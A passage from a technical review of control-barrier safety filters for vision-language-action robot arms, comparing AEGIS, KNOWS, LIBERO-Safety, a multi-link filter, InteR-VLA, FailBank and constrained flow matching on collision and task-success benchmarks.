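The filter works only if the margin meets two requirements. First, the margin's rate of change must depend directly on the command, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. A velocity command directly affects how fast the distance to the vase changes, but an acceleration command does not, because that rate depends on the hand's current speed. Engineers can fix this by including the braking distance in the margin, for example $h = d - v^2/2a$ for distance $d$, speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$. Second, every state must have at least one available command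 that satisfies the filter's condition, which is part of the definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026). A margin that ignores the motors' limits can fail this requirement, and the program may then have no solution, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026).

### AEGIS: from a camera image to a margin

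A barrier filter needs separate information about where the vase is and whether the robot should avoid it. If the filter treated every object as an obstacle, the robot could never pick anything up. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presents AEGIS, which adds this information to a barrier filter and works with an existing VLA model without retraining it.

At the start of a task, AEGIS gives a vision-language model the instruction and a camera image. It prompts the model to name the single object most likely to get in the way, including its colour and type, and to choose from a prepared list if possible. For "Pick up the black bowl", the model might answer "red milk carton". An object detector then searches the image for that phrase, and AEGIS keeps only the match with the highest confidence.

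AEGIS uses depth measurements from two cameras, one in front of the robot and one behind the scene, to convert the pixels in that region into points in space. It removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% of the remaining points that are farthest from their centre, and keeps the largest cluster. It then encloses this cluster in the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

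The margin between two ellipsoids is harder to calculate than the distance between two points. AEGIS uses a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. If the obstacle's ellipsoid lies entirely on the far side of the plane, the two cannot overlap, and $h$ is the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. A badly tilted plane would make $h$ too small and block harmless movements, so AEGIS rotates the plane around the gripper during the motion to keep $h$ as large as possible.

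Every 50 milliseconds, the quadratic program checks the VLA model's command against the limit and corrects the command if necessary. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, less than 2% of the cycle. Recognising the obstacle takes longer, but it happens before the arm moves.

AEGIS uses $\alpha = 10$ and models the hand's velocity as 0.2 m/s times the command. If commands run from −1 to 1, the hand approaches an obstacle along one axis at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the filter starts to act only when the margin is below 2 cm. A 2 cm error in the obstacle's position can therefore mean that the margin is gone before the filter starts to slow the hand.

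### The assumptions of the AEGIS theorem

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper assembly will not collide with the obstacle. Their theorem states three assumptions:

- AEGIS has assessed the danger accurately, so it has named and located the right obstacle.
- It has filtered the depth points precisely.
- It has represented the obstacle completely, so that one ellipsoid strictly encloses the whole obstacle and the other the whole gripper assembly.

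The proof also assumes that the robot starts with a positive margin and that the program enforces the barrier condition from then on. The second assumption depends on several others, which *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) lists for filters of this type. The obstacle must stay still, the filter must know the robot's state exactly, a permitted command must always exist, and the robot must carry out each command as the model of its motion predicts, in continuous time.

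Even when all of these hold, the theorem covers only the gripper assembly and the one obstacle that AEGIS has identified. It does not rule out the forearm knocking over the milk carton, or the gripper hitting a glass next to the carton.

One of the processing steps can also violate the third assumption. Discarding the farthest 20% of points removes stray measurements, but some of those points may belong to the obstacle. On a tall bottle, the farthest points are mostly at the cap and the base. The ellipsoid encloses all the remaining points, but its top may still be below the cap. The program would then keep the gripper away from the ellipsoid but still let it hit the bottle.

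### Results on SafeLIBERO

Only testing can establish how often these assumptions hold. For their tests, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark based on LIBERO, a widely used set of manipulation tasks. They chose 16 tasks, four from each of four suites, and added everyday objects as obstacles. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle close to the target object and one with it directly in the arm's path. They ran each of the resulting 32 scenarios 50 times with the objects in different positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

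The VLA model was π0.5, a newer version of the π0 model used in the earlier household tests. In one setting the model could move the robot's hand but not rotate it, and in the other it could use the hand's full range of motion.

| Setting | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only, all suites | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
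| Full motion, all suites | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Full motion, Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Full motion, Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Full motion, Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Full motion, Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

On average, the filter raised the model's success rate, even though it overrides the model. Hu and colleagues explain that without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid or blocked the object the arm was supposed to pick up.

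The exception is the suite of long tasks, where AEGIS with full motion lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3% and made the average episode longer. With translation only, it raised success in the same suite from 35.8% to 43.8%. Hu and colleagues observe that a correction can push the arm into positions that are rare in the VLA model's training data, after which the model may fail to resume the task.

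A collision does not end an episode in SafeLIBERO, so the success rate includes runs in which the robot hit something and still finished the task. The table doesn't show how often it finished without a collision, but Agarwal's re-run of AEGIS in September 2026 does. He used the published code with full motion and replaced the vision-language model that names the obstacle with one from another company. The robot completed the task without a collision in 49.75% of episodes, up from 15.06% without a filter. It disturbed the obstacle in 30.75% of episodes, compared with 83.44% without a filter, and completed the task, with or without a collision, in 64.88%. These collision and success rates are close to the original ones, which suggests that the result does not depend on one particular model for naming obstacles.

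According to Agarwal, the benchmark's code counts a collision whenever the obstacle's movements along the three axes add up to more than 1 millimetre, even if the robot pushed it indirectly. This strict definition could include trivial nudges, but in the re-run, collisions without the filter moved the obstacle by a median of 14.8 cm.

### Why three in ten episodes still ended in a collision

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception rather than to the control calculation. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, the detector may put the object in the wrong place, or removing points may make it appear too small. They also report that parts of the arm outside the gripper's ellipsoid sometimes hit things. They do not say how many collisions each cause produced.

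Another of Agarwal's experiments suggests that perception matters less than they thought. He took the obstacle's exact shape and position from the simulator and gave them to a filter that guarded only the gripper. Collisions fell from 31.3% to 21.9%. Perfect perception removed less than a third of the collisions, so the rest must have other causes, such as the unguarded parts of the arm.

The paper also plots the margin during one run. The margin falls as the gripper approaches the obstacle, then stays above zero, which confirms that the program enforces the condition it receives. However, the margin covers only the chosen obstacle, so it could also stay above zero while the gripper was hitting a glass that nobody had named.

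Hu and colleagues also tested AEGIS on a real arm, with two tasks and two levels of difficulty. The filtered model avoided the obstacles that the unfiltered model hit. Hu and colleagues show these trials on video but report no success or collision rates for them, so almost all the evidence for AEGIS comes from simulation.

### Finding the target in the model's own attention

Naming the obstacle takes too long to repeat at every step, and the answer becomes outdated if someone moves the milk carton. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a faster filter called KNOWS. It works out which object the robot is about to handle and treats every other object as an obstacle.

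It gets this information from the VLA model's attention weights, which determine how much each patch of the camera image contributes when the model produces an action. The model calculates many sets of weights in parallel, in units called heads. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads during four episodes and looked for the one that put the most weight on the correct object, which was the object to grasp while the arm was reaching and the destination while it was placing. Head 3 in layer 12 of π0.5 did this best, and they used it in all the main tests.

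At each control step, KNOWS goes through the following procedure:

1. A segmentation model outlines the movable objects, and depth data update the centre of each object's ellipsoid. The ellipsoids keep the shape they had at the start.
2. The filter adds up the attention on each object over several recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, since a large object would otherwise score highly just for covering more patches.
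3. If one object is clearly ahead, the filter exempts it. If none is, every object counts as an obstacle.
4. A quadratic program corrects the command, with one barrier constraint per obstacle. If no permitted command exists, the arm stops.

Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, because the model has already done most of the computation. The whole procedure takes 49.3 milliseconds, mainly for segmentation, depth processing and the program. At 20 Hz, that leaves less than a millisecond to spare. The VLA model needs about another 30 milliseconds per step, averaged over the actions in a chunk. Park and colleagues ran the model on a second graphics card, and a robot with a single small computer would probably have to run the filter more slowly.

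They tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO and added a third level in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared it with a simplified version of AEGIS that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Obstacle | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, fixed obstacle | Collisions, KNOWS | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, fixed obstacle | Safe success, KNOWS |
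|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% | 11.5% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| In the path | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% | 20.0% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

"Safe success" means the robot completed the task without a collision. When the obstacle stayed still, KNOWS did slightly worse than the fixed version, which had the advantage of exact data. When the obstacle moved, the fixed version was hardly better than no filter, while KNOWS did about as well as it had with a still obstacle.

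Like AEGIS, KNOWS had difficulty with long tasks. In the long-task suite, it completed fewer tasks than the unfiltered model at all three levels, for example 35.0% against 47.0% with an obstacle in the path. Park and colleagues describe their margin as practical, not as a formal certificate against collisions.

KNOWS has a weakness that the collision rates don't measure. It chooses which objects to protect using the attention of the VLA model it is supposed to restrain, whereas AEGIS uses a separate model that interprets the instruction. If the VLA model mistakes the vase for the bowl and reaches for it, its attention will probably be on the vase, so the filter will exempt the vase from protection. The gripper can then knock the vase over without violating any constraint.

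The same paper gives some evidence that the attention signal is worse when it matters more. In 80 episodes with long tasks, attention on the right object early in the episode predicted success with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Failing runs therefore tended to have weaker attention on the right object. When attention is spread out, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle, which may keep the robot from finishing the task but does no harm. It is dangerous, however, when the model focuses firmly on the wrong object.

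### Learning to avoid obstacles

Developers could also train the VLA model to avoid obstacles by itself. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. The benchmark, which is separate from the similarly named SafeLIBERO, has 75 tasks in five suites. The suites cover grasping objects by a safe part, working with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding a hand that holds an object, and refusing dangerous instructions. Each suite has three levels of difficulty.

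To produce training data, a person specified a few key positions for each task, such as where to grasp and place an object. A conventional motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene then generated complete paths around the obstacles. People screened the results, leaving 19,664 collision-free demonstrations.

Training π0.5 on safe demonstrations greatly reduced collisions. Without any training for these tasks, the model collided in 75.7% of trials. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, it still collided in 60.3%. In one of the hardest tests, where the robot had to avoid an unfamiliar object held in a hand, a version trained on 500 safe demonstrations per task collided in 10.0% of trials, and a version trained on only 50 per task collided in 12.7%.

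These rates are lower than those of the filters on SafeLIBERO, but the benchmarks use different scenes and define collisions differently, so the difference does not show that training works better. In the test with the hand, the trained model completed only 51.3% of trials. Many of the failures involved no collision. Instead, the arm hesitated, swung back and forth until time ran out, moved into a position it couldn't leave, or picked up the wrong object. The conventional planner completed 87.0% of the same trials without any collisions, which shows how much its exact knowledge of the scene helps.

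The model's learned behavior also depends on the situations in its training data. In the suite with clutter on a table, rearranging the objects raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, while unfamiliar objects raised it only to 3.3%. A barrier filter doesn't need earlier examples of an arrangement, as long as it gets the correct positions. It is therefore a reasonable addition to a trained model, whose training should leave the filter fewer commands to correct.

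### Filtering a whole action chunk

The LIBERO-Safety paper also proposes such a filter, and it differs from AEGIS in what it corrects. A filter that corrects each action in a chunk separately can change one sharply and leave the next alone, so that the arm jerks. Cui and colleagues therefore correct all $H$ actions in the chunk together, by minimising

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\|u_k - u_k^{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\|u_k - u_{k-1}\|^2 + \rho\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\xi_k$$

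subject to

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0$$

The first sum keeps the chunk close to what the VLA model proposed, as in the ordinary filter. The second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring actions, which spreads a correction over several actions. The weights $\lambda$ and $\rho$ set the importance of the second and third sums. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a chosen safety distance. The filter calculates future margins using a model of how the robot will move under each command.

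The slack variables $\xi_k$ let the program violate the barrier condition for a penalty. Suppose the margin is 2 cm and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The next margin should then be at least 1 cm, but with a slack of 1.5 cm it may be as low as −0.5 cm. If the chosen safety distance is 3 cm, the hand is still 2.5 cm from the obstacle, so a small violation need not mean a collision. The slack also prevents the barrier condition from leaving the program without a solution.

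According to the paper, the constraint keeps the robot in the safe set for the whole chunk, but this guarantee holds only if every slack variable is zero. Otherwise safety is one of several goals traded off in the optimization, much like the penalties used in training. A very large $\rho$ makes violations rare but doesn't rule them out.

A filter that checks a whole chunk of actions in advance runs only when a new chunk arrives, so if someone puts a glass in the arm's path halfway through, nothing corrects the remaining actions until the next chunk. It can also miss unsafe commands created when other software merges two chunks. A filter that checks each action just before it reaches the motors avoids both problems, although its corrections may be less smooth.

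Cui and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot with one task, moving a blue bowl onto a white plate while a fragile bottle stood in the way. The VLA model π0 knocked the bottle over without the filter, but with it the arm went around the bottle and completed the task. Cui and colleagues say the method greatly reduces jerky corrections, but they report no measurements of smoothness, success or collisions that compare it with a filter that corrects one action at a time.

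## What weakens a motion filter during deployment

AEGIS guards the gripper against one obstacle, which it locates at the start of the task. In a working kitchen, the forearm can hit a glass that the gripper has cleared, or someone can move the glass while the arm is reaching. Sometimes no command satisfies the filter's condition. Even when a filter prevents a collision, it may leave the arm in a position from which the control policy can't finish the task. Agarwal's multi-link filter extends AEGIS to cover the forearm and follow a moving hazard, and tests of it measure how much each change helps.

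### Guarding the wrist and forearm

An arm reaching across a table sweeps its forearm through far more space than its gripper. The multi-link filter encloses these parts in five ellipsoids. Three overlap along the forearm, and the others cover the wrist and the gripper. Each has its own margin $h_k$, and one quadratic program has to satisfy all five constraints at once. Leaving out the terms for the rotating planes that AEGIS also uses, they are

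$$\nabla h_k \cdot G_k(x)\,u \ge -\alpha h_k(x), \qquad k = 1,\ldots,5$$

Here $u$ is the commanded motion of the hand, and $G_k$ converts it into the motion of ellipsoid $k$. The filter needs this conversion because the control policy commands only the hand. The conversion is approximate because an arm with seven joints can move its elbow while its hand stays still. $G_k$ assumes the joints move as little as possible, but the simulated arm's controller doesn't always choose that motion. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid.

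With the same camera-based perception, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced the collision rate on SafeLIBERO from 31.3% to 25.2%. The remaining collisions were also milder, moving the obstacle by a median of 3.3 cm instead of 14.8 cm. With exact obstacle data from the simulator, the same change reduced the collision rate from 21.9% to 14.4%. Agarwal does not break down the remaining 14.4%, but the unguarded elbow, the approximation in $G_k$ and objects that the arm pushes into the obstacle could all contribute.

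Overall task success was about the same with the five-ellipsoid filter (61.6%) as without a filter (60.0%), but three-quarters of the successful runs without a filter included a collision. The filter increased the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but then failed the task from 1.5% to 21.9%.

### Following a hazard that moves

The multi-link filter corrects commands 20 times a second but updates the hazard's position only every fifth step, or every 250 milliseconds. If someone slides a glass along the counter at 50 mm/s, it moves 12.5 mm between updates, which is enough to use up a 10 mm safety margin.

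The filter identifies the hazard and fits an ellipsoid to it once, as AEGIS does. It then moves the ellipsoid using optical flow, which follows small patches of an image from frame to frame. The tracker takes the median shift in the image of a grid of points on the hazard and converts it into a new position in space. It uses one fixed camera and assumes that the hazard keeps its original height, shape and orientation, so it can track a glass that slides but not one that somebody lifts or tips over. If the shift is implausibly large or the patch no longer resembles the hazard, the tracker keeps the last accepted position and searches nearby.

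Agarwal tested the filter in simulation with a stationary hazard and with a hazard moving at 50 mm/s in five patterns. In the "escape" conditions, the hazard moves a fixed distance and stops. In the "shuttle" it moves back and forth, and in the "orbit" it moves in a circle of 25 mm radius. Each condition had 624 episodes. The comparison included AEGIS and OSCBF, a filter that corrects joint torques and models the robot as spheres. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

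| Hazard motion | No filter | AEGIS | OSCBF | Multi-link filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49% | 22.76% | 57.85% | 21.15% |
| Escape, 50 mm | 72.76% | 42.47% | 57.69% | 25.32% |
| Escape, 150 mm | 53.04% | 40.22% | 41.83% | 24.52% |
| Escape, 300 mm | 45.99% | 29.17% | 31.73% | 22.44% |
| Shuttle, 300 mm | 59.62% | 41.67% | 44.71% | 36.54% |
| Orbit, 25 mm radius | 78.85% | 38.14% | 59.94% | 33.65% |
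| Mean | 65.62% | 35.74% | 48.96% | 27.27% |

On average, the multi-link filter raised the share of episodes completed without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%, compared with 44.90% for AEGIS and 41.88% for OSCBF. The difference between the multi-link filter and AEGIS is statistically significant for collisions but not for safe completion. AEGIS did nearly as well as the multi-link filter when the hazard stayed still, but its collision rate almost doubled when the hazard moved 50 mm. The multi-link filter's collision rate rose by about four percentage points, which suggests that tracking accounts for most of its advantage in these tests.

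The results for OSCBF are weak evidence on whether filtering torques is a worse approach, because its spheres don't cover the open fingertips and nobody tuned it for these scenes. When Agarwal gave it a larger shape around the hazard, its collision rate in the longest escape fell to 25.8%, which was not significantly different from the multi-link filter's.

Further tests in the same condition separated the sources of error. Collisions occurred in 30.3% of episodes when the hazard's estimated position stayed frozen, and in 22.4% with optical flow. The rate fell to 20.2% when the simulator supplied the true motion, and to 18.4% when it also supplied the exact shape.

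The 12.5 mm gap between updates mattered less than the arithmetic suggests. Neither updating at every step nor updating only once a second made a measurable difference, but collisions rose to 28.4% when the interval reached two seconds. The tracker's position estimate was off by about 48 mm at every update rate, which probably hides the effect of a short delay. Most of that error came from the initial fit, since 37 mm remained when the simulator supplied the true motion.

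Rerunning the object detector at regular intervals didn't help either, with collisions at 30.1%, about the same as with a frozen estimate. To avoid switching to another object, the system rejected any new detection more than 50 mm from the last accepted position, so it also rejected correct detections when the object had moved farther than that. Each new fit also changed the ellipsoid's shape slightly. With a stationary hazard, repeated fitting raised collisions by 8.8 percentage points. Detection is also slow, taking 458 milliseconds on a laptop compared with 3.1 for optical flow.

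Tracking doesn't correct a mistake about which object is the hazard. In six of the 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the detector a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object throughout.

Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm, with four tasks and four runs of each. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. A person carried the hazard by hand, so its motion varied between runs.

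### Allowing for error and delay

The guarantee of an ordinary barrier function does not cover such a system because, as Agarwal explains, each step certifies the barrier condition only for the latest estimate of the hazard's position. He treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result and names three additions that could support a stronger guarantee: a bound on perception error, a condition for commands held between control steps, and a term for the hazard's speed. For the first, he cites 2020 work by Dean and colleagues on barrier functions that stay valid under measurement error.

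A hand moving straight towards a hazard shows what these additions do. The ordinary filter limits its approach speed $v$ to $\alpha\hat h$, where $\hat h$ is the estimated margin. Suppose that the estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, that it is $\tau$ seconds old, and that the hazard moves no faster than $w$. The true margin is then at least $\hat h - \varepsilon - w\tau$. The hazard may also be approaching the hand, which uses up part of the permitted closing speed. The limit becomes

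$$v \le \alpha(\hat h - \varepsilon - w\tau) - w$$

Suppose $\alpha = 10$ per second, the error is up to 20 mm, the hazard moves at up to 50 mm/s and the estimate is 0.25 seconds old. At an estimated margin of 60 mm, the ordinary filter would allow 600 mm/s, while the cautious one would allow 225 mm/s. The cautious filter's limit reaches zero at 37.5 mm, and at any smaller margin the hand has to back away.

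The controller holds each command for an interval $T$, during which the margin can shrink by up to $(v + w)T$. The limit above keeps this shrinkage to at most $\alpha T$ times the smallest possible true margin. If $\alpha T$ is less than 1, the hand therefore can't reach the hazard before the next command, as with the ordinary filter.

This protection holds only if $\varepsilon$ is the worst-case error, not a typical one. With an error of 48 mm, like the optical-flow tracker's, the hand would have to stay about 65 mm from the hazard's estimated surface. That would rule out many tasks in which the obstacle is next to the target. A bound can also fail under distribution shift. For example, a bound measured on milk cartons may not hold for a transparent glass, which is harder for a depth camera to measure.

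### When no command satisfies the constraints

If the constraints in a quadratic program contradict each other, the program has no solution. In the multi-link filter, standing still satisfies every constraint while all five margins are positive. Once a margin is below zero, for instance because the hazard has moved towards the arm or the tracker has revised the hazard's position, the filter requires the arm to retreat. The gripper may need to go one way and the forearm another, and there may be no single hand motion that achieves both. Adding a term for the hazard's speed makes this conflict more likely, since standing still may no longer satisfy every constraint.

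When the program has no solution, Agarwal's current implementation executes the nominal action and logs the event, so it fails open, probably just when its estimate places the arm too close to the hazard. He does not report how often this happened in the tests and leaves safe fallback behaviour to future work. KNOWS stops the arm in the same situation, and the LIBERO-Safety filter relies on its slack variables. Stopping in the path of a moving object can also cause a collision, so a robot needs a better plan for this case than a default in the filter's code.

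A filter can also find a permitted command that doesn't help the robot reach its target. If a vase stands exactly between the hand and the target, the permitted command nearest to "straight ahead" is to slow down and stop. The control policy may then keep issuing "straight ahead", leaving the hand stuck.

### How the control policy responds to corrections

Hu and colleagues suspected that AEGIS did badly on long tasks because its corrections pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA model's training data. Such a distribution shift, caused by the filter itself, may make the model hesitate or behave erratically.

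*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle always on the direct path. The filter followed AEGIS's method. After training on 200 demonstrations of the direct path, π0.5 collided in every unfiltered run but completed the tasks in 30% and 45% of runs, respectively. With the filter, it never collided but completed each task in only 5% of runs. GR00T N1.5, another VLA model, was less sensitive to the filter. Its success with the drawer fell from 70% to 40%, but its success with the sponge stayed about the same, at 40% compared with 35%.

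Their remedy, InteR-VLA, keeps the filter and changes the demonstrations. One version adds demonstrations in which the arm takes a curved path, or passes to the left or right of its usual path, even though no obstacle blocks it. The other adds demonstrations in which the arm goes over or around either side of an obstacle in its way. The total stays at 200 demonstrations, and collecting them doesn't require running the filter. The table shows how often the robot completed the task without a collision in each set of 20 runs.

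| Task and model | Direct paths, no filter | Direct paths, filter | Varied paths, filter | Obstacle avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The paper's headline increase, from 0% to 90%, compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The effect of the new demonstrations alone is the difference from the second column of results, which is still large. Whether the obstacle was bigger, of an unfamiliar type or in a new place, both versions of InteR-VLA still beat the filtered model trained on direct paths by at least 20 percentage points.

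Variety seems to matter more than quantity. With 50 added demonstrations instead of 150, the two versions still reached 50% and 60% on the sponge task, compared with 5% for direct paths. Avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task also helped with the drawer. A model trained on 100 of them and 100 direct drawer-closing demonstrations closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs.

Huang and colleagues support the method with a short proof. Let $p_0$ describe how often each state occurs in the direct demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the same for the added ones, and $p_S$ the same for the robot running with its filter. If the added demonstrations make up a share $\beta$ of the data, the whole set has the distribution

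$$p' = (1-\beta)\,p_0 + \beta\,p_\nu$$

The triangle inequality implies that if $p_\nu$ is closer to $p_S$ than $p_0$ is, then $p'$ is closer too. In practice, this depends on whether the added demonstrations resemble the states that the filter produces, which was inferred from the robot's success and not measured. The proof also treats $p_S$ as fixed, although $p_S$ changes when the retrained model moves the robot differently.

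There were no collisions in runs with the filter, a much better record than AEGIS has in simulation. But the scenes were simple, most with one obstacle, and two tasks on one arm are limited evidence that the filter would do as well elsewhere.

### FailBank: learning from corrections that never ran

*Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes FailBank, which also changes the control policy but then runs the robot without a filter. FailBank uses the filter as a teacher. While the VLA model controls a simulated arm, a barrier filter with exact object positions calculates how it would correct each action, but the arm executes the original action. Running without the filter matters because an active filter also causes failures. In 46 paired runs, switching it on turned five failures into successes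 and eight successes into failures.

The system keeps useful corrections made well before contact, along with successful actions that needed no correction. It weights each record by what happened next and trains a small add-on to the model. It accepts the add-on only if the model's predictions on separate data have not worsened too much.

The data came from one task, placing a mango in a container without disturbing nearby objects, and the model was tested on ten tasks of this kind from the VLA-Arena benchmark. "Cost" is the total of the penalties in each run for touching or knocking over protected objects, excluding any penalties already present at the start.

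| Method | Success, π0.5 | Cost, π0.5 | Success, π0 | Cost, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 66.0% | 47.8 | 47.5% | 10.6 |
| AEGIS | 49.1% | 29.0 | 44.9% | 6.3 |
| FailBank, no filter | 74.5% | 30.8 | 54.4% | 8.1 |

FailBank clearly improved task success, but the evidence that it improved safety is weaker. The average cost fell, but paired tests found no consistent reduction across starting positions (p = 0.085 for π0.5 and 0.13 for π0). In the harder apple task, runs with very high costs became rarer, but the share of runs with no cost at all fell from 36.0% to 6.7%. If the protected object is a thin glass, the first touch may break it. Cui, Liu and colleagues say their comparison does not establish that FailBank is safer than AEGIS. They also found no reliable benefit with moving obstacles.

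The filter's corrections also don't account for all of the improvement. In the same apple task, the original model succeeded in 8.0% of runs and FailBank succeeded in 34.2%. A version trained with corrections in random directions succeeded in 20.0%, so nearly half of the gain didn't depend on the direction of the correction.

A filter can also block a task almost entirely. In the study's harder onion task, π0.5 succeeded in 81.3% of runs without a filter and incurred almost no cost. With AEGIS, it succeeded in 1.3%. Adding AEGIS back to the model trained with FailBank reduced success from 84.7% to 2.7%. The teacher filter reduced success to zero even with exact object positions, so a filter can cause this collapse without perception errors.

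In a replay of one run, the onion lay near bottles that the robot had to leave alone, and AEGIS kept steering the gripper away from the onion as well as the bottles until time ran out. The teacher filter enlarges each protected object by 4 cm and adds a 2 cm margin, which leaves less room than the bottles' shapes require. Training cannot help a filtered robot grasp a target inside the forbidden zone. InteR-VLA's varied demonstrations teach a control policy to continue after a detour, but that helps only if the filter leaves some route to the target. For the onion, engineers would need tighter shapes around the bottles or a smaller margin, and both require more accurate perception.

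### Barriers inside action generation

Another approach corrects the motion while the model is still producing it. π0.5 generates an action chunk by flow matching. It starts with random numbers and refines them in about ten steps. At each step, the network calculates a direction $v_\theta$ from the unfinished chunk $A$ and the observation $o$, and the program updates the chunk:

$$A \leftarrow A + \Delta\tau \, v_\theta(A, o)$$

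where $\Delta\tau$ is the step size. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, add a barrier check after each update:

1. The program adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict where the hand will be at each of the next ten control steps.
2. It calculates the margin $B_j$ at each predicted position, which is the distance to an obstacle minus 10 mm.
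3. If the margin falls too fast anywhere, so that $B_j < (1-\gamma)B_{j-1}$, it looks for the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies the condition throughout.
4. It applies the change and returns the chunk to the network for the next update.

A collision predicted for the tenth action can therefore change the first, and the network can adjust the rest of the motion to fit the correction. If a filter acts on finished commands, the network cannot adjust until the next chunk.

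On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The largest difference was in the long tasks, where success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. But the new method took obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS estimated them from images. In Agarwal's tests, exact obstacle data alone reduced collisions by nine percentage points for a filter on the gripper, so such data could account for the whole five-point advantage in collision avoidance. The gain in task success is harder to explain that way, because exact shapes did not raise success in the moving-hazard tests. That gain is reasonable evidence that a model handles corrections better when it receives them during generation.

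Like AEGIS, the method protects only the end of the arm. It represents obstacles as spheres, and English and colleagues suspect that these approximations sometimes leave too little clearance. Episodes took 14% more steps on average than with AEGIS.

*ActSafeGuard* (2026) also applies its limits during training. It shortens any update that would take an action outside the permitted range, and the model learns to move along the boundary instead of pushing against it. People still have to specify the limits by hand or derive them from demonstrations. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025), an earlier planner tested on mazes, simulated walking and block stacking, separates prediction from correction. Its evaluation also counts how often the planner gets trapped, which is useful for any filter because a robot can get stuck without ever colliding with anything.

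### What is lost without an external filter

Huang and colleagues tested their trained π0.5 models on the sponge task with the filter switched off. The model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The model trained on obstacle avoidance did so in 65% and 35%. With the filter on, both models avoided collisions in every run. Surprisingly, the model trained to avoid obstacles did worse without the filter. This may be chance, since there were so few runs, or it may be because a curved path can miss an obstacle that stands on the direct one.

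These figures show that the main drawback of relying on training alone is weaker protection when the obstacle is unlike those in the demonstrations. An external filter doesn't depend on such examples, and at every step it calculates a margin that an engineer can log and inspect. A model trained by FailBank provides no such margin at runtime, but it needs no depth data and avoids the increase of about 24% that AEGIS added to the time for each step.

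A barrier inside action generation keeps an explicit limit, but it shares the weaknesses of the LIBERO-Safety filter, which also checks a whole chunk of actions in advance. At 20 Hz, a ten-action chunk takes half a second to run, and a glass sliding at 50 mm/s moves 25 mm in that time. A small filter on the final command is therefore still useful, and it would have less to correct if the chunk already steered the robot around the glass.

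## Learned filters for hazards that geometry does not describe

A robot arm can spill a bag of sweets, tear a packet or topple a stack of plates without going near anything it was told to avoid. A barrier filter needs a margin that a program can calculate. For collisions, it can use the distance to the obstacle, but nobody has a formula for how close an open bag is to spilling. That depends on where the sweets lie in the bag, how stiff the bag is and how fast the hand is pulling, and cameras show little of this. People can recognise a spill in a photograph, however, so researchers have tried to learn the margin from labelled images.

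### When failure is already certain

The learned filters predict what an action will lead to using a world model, a neural network trained on recordings of a robot at work. Its encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a list of numbers called the latent state, $z$. A second part takes $z$ and a possible action $a$ and predicts the next latent state, $f(z,a)$. A program can apply this second part repeatedly to predict the result of a series of actions without moving the arm.

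Another network, the failure classifier, outputs a number $\ell(z)$ that is negative if something has visibly gone wrong, such as sweets on the table, and positive otherwise. This is no use as a filter by itself, because it turns negative only after the spill. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, extends it into the future by giving each state a value:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(f(z,a))\Big\}$$

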